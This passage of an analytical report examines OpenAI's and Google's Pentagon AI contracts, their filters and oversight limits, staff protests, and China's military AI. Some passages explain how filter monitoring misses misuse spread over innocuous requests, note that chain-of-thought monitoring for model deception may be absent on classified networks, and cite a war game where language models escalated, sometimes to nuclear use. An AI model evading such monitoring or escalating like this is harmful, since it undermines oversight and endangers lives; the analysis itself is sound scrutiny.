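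OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. Mulligan named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman saying that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this exclusion, partly because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Even if it does, the exclusion applies to agencies rather than to intelligence analysis, which people elsewhere in the military also do. It may not be permanent either, since Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

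The amendments are still some evidence that a supplier can obtain better terms. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the last talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic failed because the Pentagon insisted on analysing large amounts of data about Americans, which OpenAI's new clause appears to forbid. Either the Pentagon gave OpenAI within days a term it had refused Anthropic, or it interprets the clause more narrowly than OpenAI does. The pressure for the amendments came largely from employees, users and outside lawyers, so they are only partly due to OpenAI's own care. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced further changes to these clauses.

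### What OpenAI can detect and block

OpenAI relies on technical controls as much as on the contract. It keeps its models in the cloud and does not install them on devices in the field, such as drones. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, so its models cannot power them. That is probably right for some weapons. A drone loses access to a cloud model when an enemy jams its radio link, and an interceptor may have to act before a cloud model could respond.

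Where the link works, however, a model in the cloud can steer a drone just as a distant human pilot can, as Astral Codex Ten's anonymously written *All Lawful Use* points out. The hosting rule also covers only the model, not what it produces. An engineer could have OpenAI's model write target-recognition software in the cloud, then install that software on a drone without putting the model on board.

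The next control is OpenAI's filters, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that can block a larger one from some actions. They could stop a user who openly asks the model to profile every member of an American protest group. The same project would be much harder to detect if it came as thousands of separate questions about individuals, each of which might belong to a lawful investigation.

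Rare misuse is also hard to find among ordinary work. Suppose, with invented figures, that military users send a million requests a day and ten of them cross a red line. A filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It produces about 1,009 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, OpenAI needs about 21 cleared staff working eight hours a day. If the filter blocked flagged requests automatically instead, about 1,000 legitimate requests would fail every day, some perhaps during an operation.

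Cleared staff could supply context that a filter lacks. An engineer who sits with a planning team may learn that a list of buildings is a list of targets. But the February contract document that The Intercept obtained describes the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system. It allows OpenAI to place them in settings that include combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The released text doesn't show that they may inspect anyone's work or report a concern to OpenAI. The military has over two million service members, so a few engineers could observe only a small part of the military's use of the system. A national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would give the engineers a meaningful part in sensitive work.

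All these controls are weakest when the model is used for decision support. An officer might give the model reports on 40 vehicles and ask it to rank them by how likely they are to carry missiles. The officer then approves the top five as targets after a glance, or another program reads the list and sends drones to attack those five. The model ran in the cloud, and the filter received a reasonable question about intelligence. An engineer in the room might have noticed what happened next, but OpenAI would not learn of it from the request. The contract clause probably does not apply either, because OpenAI's model only ranked the vehicles, and the officer or the other program directed the weapons.

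A filter could catch some of these cases if the other program sent its requests in a recognisable pattern, such as one every few seconds with map coordinates. But OpenAI could be certain only if it knew which systems receive the model's answers and what they do with them. The claim that it can "independently verify" compliance with its red lines therefore seems too strong when the harmful step happens outside its own system.

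### When a filter blocks something lawful

The filters matter most when they block a use the law permits, because otherwise they only enforce rules the Pentagon must already follow. Yet the contract allows all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which term controls if a filter blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters and other safeguards, but it hasn't published the clause that gives it this right.

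Altman's remarks to staff in early March suggest that the arrangement is less secure. He told staff they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the filters last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them, the protection they provide depends on OpenAI having a better model than its rivals. In the simple bargaining model, each refusal raises *c*, the cost of the supplier's conditions, and xAI's arrival lowers *s*, the cost of switching.

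OpenAI's legal position has also weakened since February. Trump's June memorandum puts pressure on any filter that a supplier can update alone or use to block requests. In September the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's trained refusals as a way of manipulating a product, and a filter that blocks lawful requests might face the same objection. Tillipman reports a draft rule for civilian agencies that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. No public record shows that the Pentagon has used any of these measures against OpenAI.

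### Whether OpenAI's limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's

OpenAI wrote in February that its red lines were "more enforceable" than Anthropic's because of its cloud hosting, filters and security-cleared staff. The claim is plausible with respect to technical access, since Anthropic told a court that Claude Gov's filter gives it no such control. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, however, reports that Claude Gov's filters could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers monitored queries. Anthropic's later statements in court are better evidence about its own system, though the two accounts might describe different deployments.

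Anthropic's position on the contract's wording was stronger. It wanted explicit bans that would apply regardless of what the government considered lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's published language in effect let the Pentagon do anything lawful, as long as it followed policies that it could change whenever it wanted. Bullock said this before the March additions, which improved the surveillance terms but left the weapons clause unchanged. A State Department official also described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

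OpenAI thus accepted weaker wording in exchange for more control over the running system. This could be a good trade, since a filter can block a harmful use before it happens, while a contract claim comes only afterwards. In the abstract of a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) says that OpenAI's safeguards and control of the cloud may restrict use more than the terms Anthropic asked for. That depends on what the filters block, and OpenAI has released no test results, list of blocked uses or count of refusals that would let an outsider judge.

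The Pentagon's behaviour is also puzzling if OpenAI's account is complete. Officials called Anthropic dangerous partly because they thought it could disable Claude during an operation, which it could not. They then signed with a company that says it can update its filters while the military is using the model. Perhaps they trusted OpenAI more, or were in too much of a hurry to care. OpenAI's control may also be narrower than its public description suggests.

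OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon crossed a red line. Tillipman doubts this is much protection. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. The 2025 prototype awards used a more flexible agreement called an "other transaction", which gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. The February document amends OpenAI's 2025 deal, so it is probably also an other transaction. Termination would also come after the forbidden use had occurred. In addition, the Pentagon had just threatened to compel another supplier to keep serving it.

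### What the unpublished contract could settle

OpenAI has declined to release the full agreement. When a user on X pressed Mulligan in March, she replied that she did not agree that she was "obligated to share contract language". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a contract for classified work may describe networks and operations that would interest an enemy, but a definition of surveillance seems less useful to one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by publishing the contract.

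The February document, one of the papers that The Intercept obtained in September, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The section might give OpenAI the right to inspect the Pentagon's use of its models and keep its filters, or it might give the Pentagon the power to overrule them. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they did not yet include those companies' contracts for classified networks, so comparing the papers reveals little about whether OpenAI won better terms.

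In another document, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document an early draft and said that it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. If so, OpenAI kept a safeguard that its customer wanted reduced. But The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the same amendment on 6 February.

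OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause is narrower, covering only cases where the technology would direct weapons independently and a rule requires human control. An unpublished clause may contain the wider ban, or the spokesperson may have been summarising the published one loosely. The full text would settle this. It would also show whether the intelligence agencies are really excluded, how the contract defines surveillance, and who prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request. Only the Pentagon's own records and OpenAI's filter logs could show how the Pentagon has used the models since.

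## Google from leaving Project Maven to a classified contract

Google has tried both staying out of military AI and taking part in it. In 2018 it gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon project, after its staff protested, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The two decisions give some evidence of what each choice achieves, although technology and politics changed a great deal in between.

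### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. Drones record far more footage than people can watch, so software that picks out vehicles or buildings saves analysts a lot of time. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the analysis was part of the process of choosing targets. Maven was therefore a decision-support system, and many of Google's staff did not want to help choose targets.

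Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the Project Maven contract and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

The company also published a set of AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says the principles led the company to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). It is less clear whether they would have ruled out Maven, because software that labels vehicles in a video does not injure anyone directly.

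DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, the sale agreement kept its technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed the pledge personally.

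### What leaving Maven achieved

Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme with its own long-term place in the Pentagon's budget. The Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence and manages targets, which is more than Maven did in 2018. Google's departure did not stop the programme. It may have delayed it, but outsiders cannot tell how fast Maven would have grown with Google's help.

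This supports the premise that the military will adopt AI anyway, at least when only one company leaves. It is weaker support for the claim that a less careful supplier fills the gap, because checking that would require comparing how Google and Palantir tested their software, and neither has published enough to do so. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to direct Maven, has questioned whether the military's haste to deploy AI is compromising rigorous testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. A different supplier might not have changed the Pentagon's pace.

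Many of the protesters wanted only to keep their own work from helping to choose whom to kill, not to end the programme, and for several years they succeeded. But Google had no part in the programme while it was growing into a targeting system, so it could not have argued for better testing from the inside. It is impossible to know whether Google would have done so had it stayed.

Leaving Maven also made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google, according to a March 2026 New York Times report that Turner quotes. They feared the company might "bow out again". Such a reputation could give a supplier more influence, because officials who know it can leave may take its objections more seriously. It could also reduce the supplier's influence if officials avoid depending on it.

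### The 2025 change to the principles

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles that no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) recounts that the two gave global competition in AI as a reason and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Hassabis has said that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. The new principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights.

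A reasonable argument for the change is that weapons a democracy uses to repel an invasion also injure people, so the old list kept Google out of work that many of its critics might consider justified. The new test, whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, lets the company consider the circumstances.

Hassabis went further and said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this cannot be true, because the announcement removed two prohibitions. He argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that a company cannot talk itself out of it when the benefits look large. Weighing each case separately may produce good decisions, but staff and customers cannot predict them. The old list had lasted less than seven years, and Google needed no one's permission to remove it.

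In May 2024, before the change, about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. By May 2025 Google had approval to run Gemini on secret and top-secret systems, so it was technically ready for classified work almost a year before it agreed terms with the Pentagon.

### What the classified contract reportedly allows

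Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon access to Gemini (Bloomberg, 2026, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*).

The detailed terms are much less certain. They come from one unnamed person who spoke to the technology news site The Information, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A second source confirmed the central term, "all lawful use", to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google has not published the contract, and the papers The Intercept obtained in September did not include it.

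The Information reports that the contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reproduces most of this wording. Google's public statement also refers to "appropriate human oversight", which makes that part of the account more credible.

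Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who also criticised OpenAI's terms, thinks the sentence on surveillance and weapons has no legal force. He says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "should not" means such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between identifying a target and the order to fire. If the words about human oversight also apply to surveillance, the sentence could be read as accepting mass surveillance as long as somebody supervises it.

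The clause's reported wording adds "including target selection" after "autonomous weapons", which is better than anything in OpenAI's published terms. A binding ban in those words might have covered software that picks targets for an officer to approve, a use that Anthropic's two limits and OpenAI's red lines mostly don't restrict. As written, the clause probably only states an intention.

Google seems to have asked for stricter limits at first. In mid-April, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) described press reports that the company had proposed barring domestic surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons without "a human in the loop". If those reports and The Information's are both accurate, the requirement changed from a human in the loop to appropriate oversight within two weeks. However, the earlier reports paraphrased the proposal, so the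 change may be smaller than it looks.

The clause on filters is defensible in part, because filters sometimes block legitimate work and Google's engineers are better placed than the Pentagon's to loosen one without breaking others. But if Google must adjust a filter at the government's request, that filter can't hold the government to a limit it objects to. Bullock told Nolan that, under these terms, Google would have to help remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its filters, so on the available evidence Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's in both wording and technical control.

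### What Google can see and teach

The contract gives the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, a connection that lets the military's own software send requests and receive answers. Managers reassured staff that Google would supply only this access. A commercial customer's requests would go to Google's computers, where Google could check them for misuse. Turner thinks the Pentagon's requests more likely go to Google servers inside a secure military site with no link back to the company. This is his guess, but The Next Web reports that Google cannot see requests or answers on classified networks that have no outside connection.

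Turner also raises a problem that the contract's critics have mostly overlooked. One of the best ways to find out whether an advanced model is deceiving its users is to read its "chain of thought", the notes it writes as it works through a task. Google's safety framework discusses this kind of monitoring. Monitoring requires trained people with access to the notes, and on a classified network those people would have to work for the government. Unless the Pentagon trains them, a safeguard that Google considers important for its commercial models may be missing when the military uses the same model. Turner hopes the military will build up this expertise itself, and does not claim that Google should read the military's work.

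Google was to lead several seminars for the Pentagon on "responsible AI" and advise on its AI strategy, according to 2025 contract papers reported by The Intercept. The seminars could teach officials how to recognise a failing model, which is one of the more convincing benefits that supporters of participation claim and does not require the company to have a veto over operations. The papers do not include the content of the seminars or show whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

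Google defended the contract mainly by pointing to the other firms that support national security. A spokesperson said Google was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of them. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and planned to continue. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Gemini was already saving thousands of hours of work every week, which is a real benefit if the work is routine and someone checks the results.

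### The drone contest

Google did withdraw from one military project that year, a $100 million contest to develop technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for autonomous drone swarms. It told the government on 11 February that it was leaving, citing a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

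This is good evidence that Google's internal review can stop a project even without the old list of exclusions. It also shows that such a review works best when a project has a stated use, as the contest did, because reviewers can then ask who might get hurt and whether the company wants to be involved. A general contract for any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to examine. If an officer later uses Gemini to write the same kind of drone instructions, Google may never find out.

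Google's official explanation for leaving limited the effect on others. If it had publicly cited safety, rivals might have thought again, or the Pentagon might have tested the technology harder. Google instead blamed a lack of resources, which the Pentagon could reasonably have believed. This avoided a quarrel with its customer but passed on none of what Google's reviewers had learned.

### Why staff pressure failed in 2026

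On the day Google signed the classified contract, more than 600 employees sent a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Many worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors or vice-presidents. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified networks, so refusing was the only way to guarantee that the company did not contribute to harm. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures, far fewer than in 2018.

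This was partly because employees had become easier to ignore. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier revolt. These changes made it harder to organise.

Many employees also did not know there was a deal to oppose. Google never announced it internally, according to Turner, who learned of it late at night from a group chat. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher says senior managers had repeatedly insisted the company would not give in to the Pentagon. Staff who believed them had little reason to protest until it was too late.

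The consequences of refusing had changed even more. In 2018 Google gave up one contract and could expect to keep the rest of its business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. The same designation could have threatened Google's cloud sales to the many companies that also work for the military. The Pentagon's January order set a deadline of 8 July for putting the "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts, so Google could not realistically wait for the pressure to pass.

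Turner had concluded early that another petition would fail. He reasoned that Google could replace 100 ordinary engineers but would struggle to replace a few stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and helped persuade him to sign the March brief supporting Anthropic in court. When the two met for lunch on 17 March, Turner hoped Dean would agree to oppose the contract and, if necessary, threaten to leave.

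He also wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and bulk profiling of people, but allowed missile defence, the use that Emil Michael and Anthropic disagreed about. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Google's cloud division would have held two of its seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by no more than ten days. A yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any advice that managers overruled. Hassabis asked two senior policy officials to evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, they never answered him.

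Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to leave does not follow from the contract's lack of binding limits. Dean might have made the threat and failed, or Pichai might have judged that losing him would be less damaging than a fight with the government. Dean left Google in August, and no public information connects his departure to the contract.

Turner's conclusion about Hassabis is better supported. Hassabis has said he prefers having a seat "at the table" to relying on formal safety rules, so that he can help make decisions when a problem arises. This is the participation argument applied inside a company. The Pentagon contract was an obvious chance to use that influence, yet the reported terms contain no binding concession to the staff who objected. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but others have little reason to rely on the same approach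 if nobody can observe its benefit.

Protests continued after the contract. Stan (2026) reported in May that DeepMind's British staff had voted 98 per cent in favour of joining two trade unions. Turner left in June, and Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that current models were "not robust enough" for such uses and that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google replied that it has a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking that they comply with its AI principles.

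Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned the same month. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she left because she did not want to help build technology that makes it easier "to escalate the brutality of war". She objected to taking part at all, so better contract terms would probably not have satisfied her. Each resignation like hers also removes someone who might have argued for caution inside the company.

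### One term for every supplier

By early May 2026, Google's terms were close to the industry norm. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" term for classified networks, and Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar wording. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements on classified AI with eight companies, including Google. According to The Next Web, xAI appears to have accepted the term without adding restrictions, but its classified contract is not public and may contain some.

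The shared term let Google tell staff, as it could not in 2018, that its rivals had agreed to the same thing and that refusing would put its other business at risk. Each company that signs strengthens this argument for the next. The term also simplifies work for the Pentagon, because planners do not have to remember what each model may be used for. Stanley defended having several suppliers by saying that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing".

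Having several suppliers should make it easier for the Pentagon to accept one company's limits on how its model is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier's ban on some use would cost the Pentagon $5 million in lost work if no other model were available. If a second model on the same network can do that work for an extra $100,000, the ban costs only $100,000.

The result is different if a concession to one company leads the others to ask for it too. Once every supplier has the same ban, no model can do the work, and the Pentagon loses the full $5 million. A standard term prevents this by letting officials refuse each request on the grounds that nobody else gets an exception. To win one, a supplier would have to offer the Pentagon more than what it would lose if the condition spread across the industry, which takes much more than a slightly better model.

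The obvious answer is for developers to refuse together, but this becomes harder as the number of suppliers grows. If each of four developers independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 24 per cent of the time. With eight developers, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. In practice, companies' decisions affect one another. Anthropic's refusal might have encouraged others to follow, but its punishment gave them a strong reason not to.

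OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every supplier the same terms as OpenAI, including the limits. Two months later, Google reportedly accepted less in its contract than OpenAI says it obtained. This suggests that either the Pentagon did not offer Google those terms in full or Google did not insist on them.

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would still have supplied its models. He thinks that Google could have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier, and that it could otherwise have walked away. A joint refusal by the three companies would have left the Pentagon with far fewer leading models. OpenAI and Google would also have risked the treatment Anthropic was already receiving.

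## Whether taking part keeps democracies ahead of China

Careful developers can keep democracies ahead of China by supplying the military only if China's armed forces are adopting AI good enough to threaten the American lead and frontier models make US forces stronger. Advocates also expect careful American suppliers to set standards that other countries follow. There is good evidence that China's military is adopting AI, but little public evidence that frontier models have given US forces an advantage, and almost none that suppliers have shaped international standards.

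### What China's military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its procurement requests to attract commercial suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests using keywords and a language model, machine-translated them, and checked the original Chinese of those they analysed. The PLA wanted software to support targeting, detect American ships and submarines, generate deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. It is particularly interested in decision-support systems because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement.

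These requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether the products worked or units adopted them. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also contains no classified documents. In a related study of 2,857 contract awards, CSET found 1,560 winners. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutes linked to defence, so the PLA's traditional suppliers still lead.

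The PLA has also begun to ask for particular Chinese models by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. These are a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Taiwan News (2025) reports that Reuters found only about a dozen such tenders in 2025 and could not verify all those seen by the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's study.

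Some of the requests are for serious military work. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a March 2025 request for a cyber training range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) states that what they discussed is unknown.

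Chinese military researchers have used American models too. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2 13B, which Meta lets people download. Meta replied that the PLA was not authorised to use the model, but it could do little to enforce this because it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA had also used OpenAI's models for intelligence work.

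### How far Chinese models trail

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute tested cyber skills only, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

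| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
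| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model appeared to be only about two months behind. CAISI included private tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, and estimated the gap at eight months. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI run the models in simple standard set-ups, without the software that developers train them to use.

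AISI's results also depended on the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the Chinese models seem to have caught up somewhat. However, AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

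A lead of a few months can make a large difference on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. On an easy task, such as summarising a routine report, both might succeed almost every time, and the lead would matter little.

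The gap may also vary by skill. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (July 2026) reported that a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat leading American models in tests of building websites. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. China is close enough that its military could use comparable AI for many jobs, but the United States still seems to lead on the hardest.

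### From a better model to a military advantage

Probasco and her colleagues warn that a lead in models does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. Suppose the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the Pentagon takes ten months to get its model to users and the PLA takes three, both militaries will be using equally good models. If the Pentagon instead meets Hegseth's 30-day target, the models it uses will be nine months ahead of the PLA's.

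This supports the advocates' view that a lead in the laboratory alone protects nobody. But users with a new model still need training, good data and the weapons to act on its output. If a planning staff finishes in one hour instead of six but the aircraft still need a day to prepare, the faster planning may make no difference.

Published measurements of what AI adds to military performance are rare. In a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco reported an estimate that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If that is roughly right, the gain is very large. The study came out before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, so it is evidence for the value of software that combines data, but only weak evidence for the value of frontier language models.

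War games have produced less encouraging results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five language models acted as the leaders of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models with much better ones, and the Pentagon does not propose to let a model run a war. The study is still a reason to test today's models the same way before military staff rely on their advice in a crisis.

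The known operations do not settle the question either. US forces used Claude against Venezuela and Iran, both far weaker than China, and no public study compares those operations with how they would have gone without it. A better test would have similar staffs plan against the same skilled opponent, half with a frontier model and half without, and compare the losses on each side.

Even if frontier models give the Pentagon an advantage, a single careful supplier may add little to it. In Epoch AI's May 2026 index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, and the differences between them are smaller than the margins of error. The best Chinese model listed, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Epoch AI found that a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months, so the Pentagon could have lost any one of the three American developers and fallen back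 by about a month at most.

A joint refusal by all the leading American developers would be far more damaging. The best open-weight models in the index are Chinese, and the Pentagon could hardly build its command systems on those, so it would have to use weaker American ones. The strategic argument is therefore a fairly strong reason for some American company to supply the military, but a weak reason for any particular company to do so unless its care makes the military's systems more dependable than a rival would have made them.

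### Unreliable systems and the cost of delay

Khlaaf and West argue that adopting unreliable AI quickly could itself weaken a country's defences. Some Chinese researchers have similar worries about their own side. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts found that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complained that they could not reproduce results when the network was under stress and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. If the PLA uses such a system anyway, its mistakes may threaten the United States more than its capabilities do.

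Advocates reply that waiting also leads to deaths, and that an enemy who sees hesitation may be more willing to attack. An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose an enemy will launch 200 drones at a base over the next six months. The present defences would let 20 through, and a new AI system would let 10 through. But the new system may have a fault that the enemy can exploit, in which case 100 would get through.

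Let *q* be the chance that the enemy finds such a fault. With the new system, the expected number of drones that get through is 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, which equals 20 when *q* is about 11 per cent. The base should use the system now if *q* is lower than that, and wait if it is higher. Nobody can estimate *q* well without testing, so the advocates' argument about the harm from delay is also an argument for testing quickly.

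The answer changes if the defenders can notice the fault and go back to the old system. If they switch back after 40 drones, half of those, or 20, will have got through. The old system will then let through 16 of the remaining 160, for a total of 36 instead of 100. In that case, the base should accept the new system as long as *q* is below about 38 per cent. Early use makes the most sense where failures are obvious and the old method is still available.

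A system that warns of a nuclear attack or interprets an enemy's intentions is different, because its first serious mistake might start a war. Probasco and colleagues worry about this in China, where the PLA wants AI to predict political events from large amounts of news and social media. If the United States moved ships as a limited warning, a Chinese system might interpret the move as preparation for an attack. Better American models would not remove this danger, and could increase it if they led both sides to decide faster. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend talks with China about decision-support systems, although they think a binding agreement is unlikely.

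### Whether American suppliers set international norms

The United States has had some success in spreading its own rules. In February 2023 the State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed, though China has not. It calls for rigorous testing and for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses". That phrase comes from the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, before any frontier developer had sold it a model, so the wording is not evidence of suppliers' influence.

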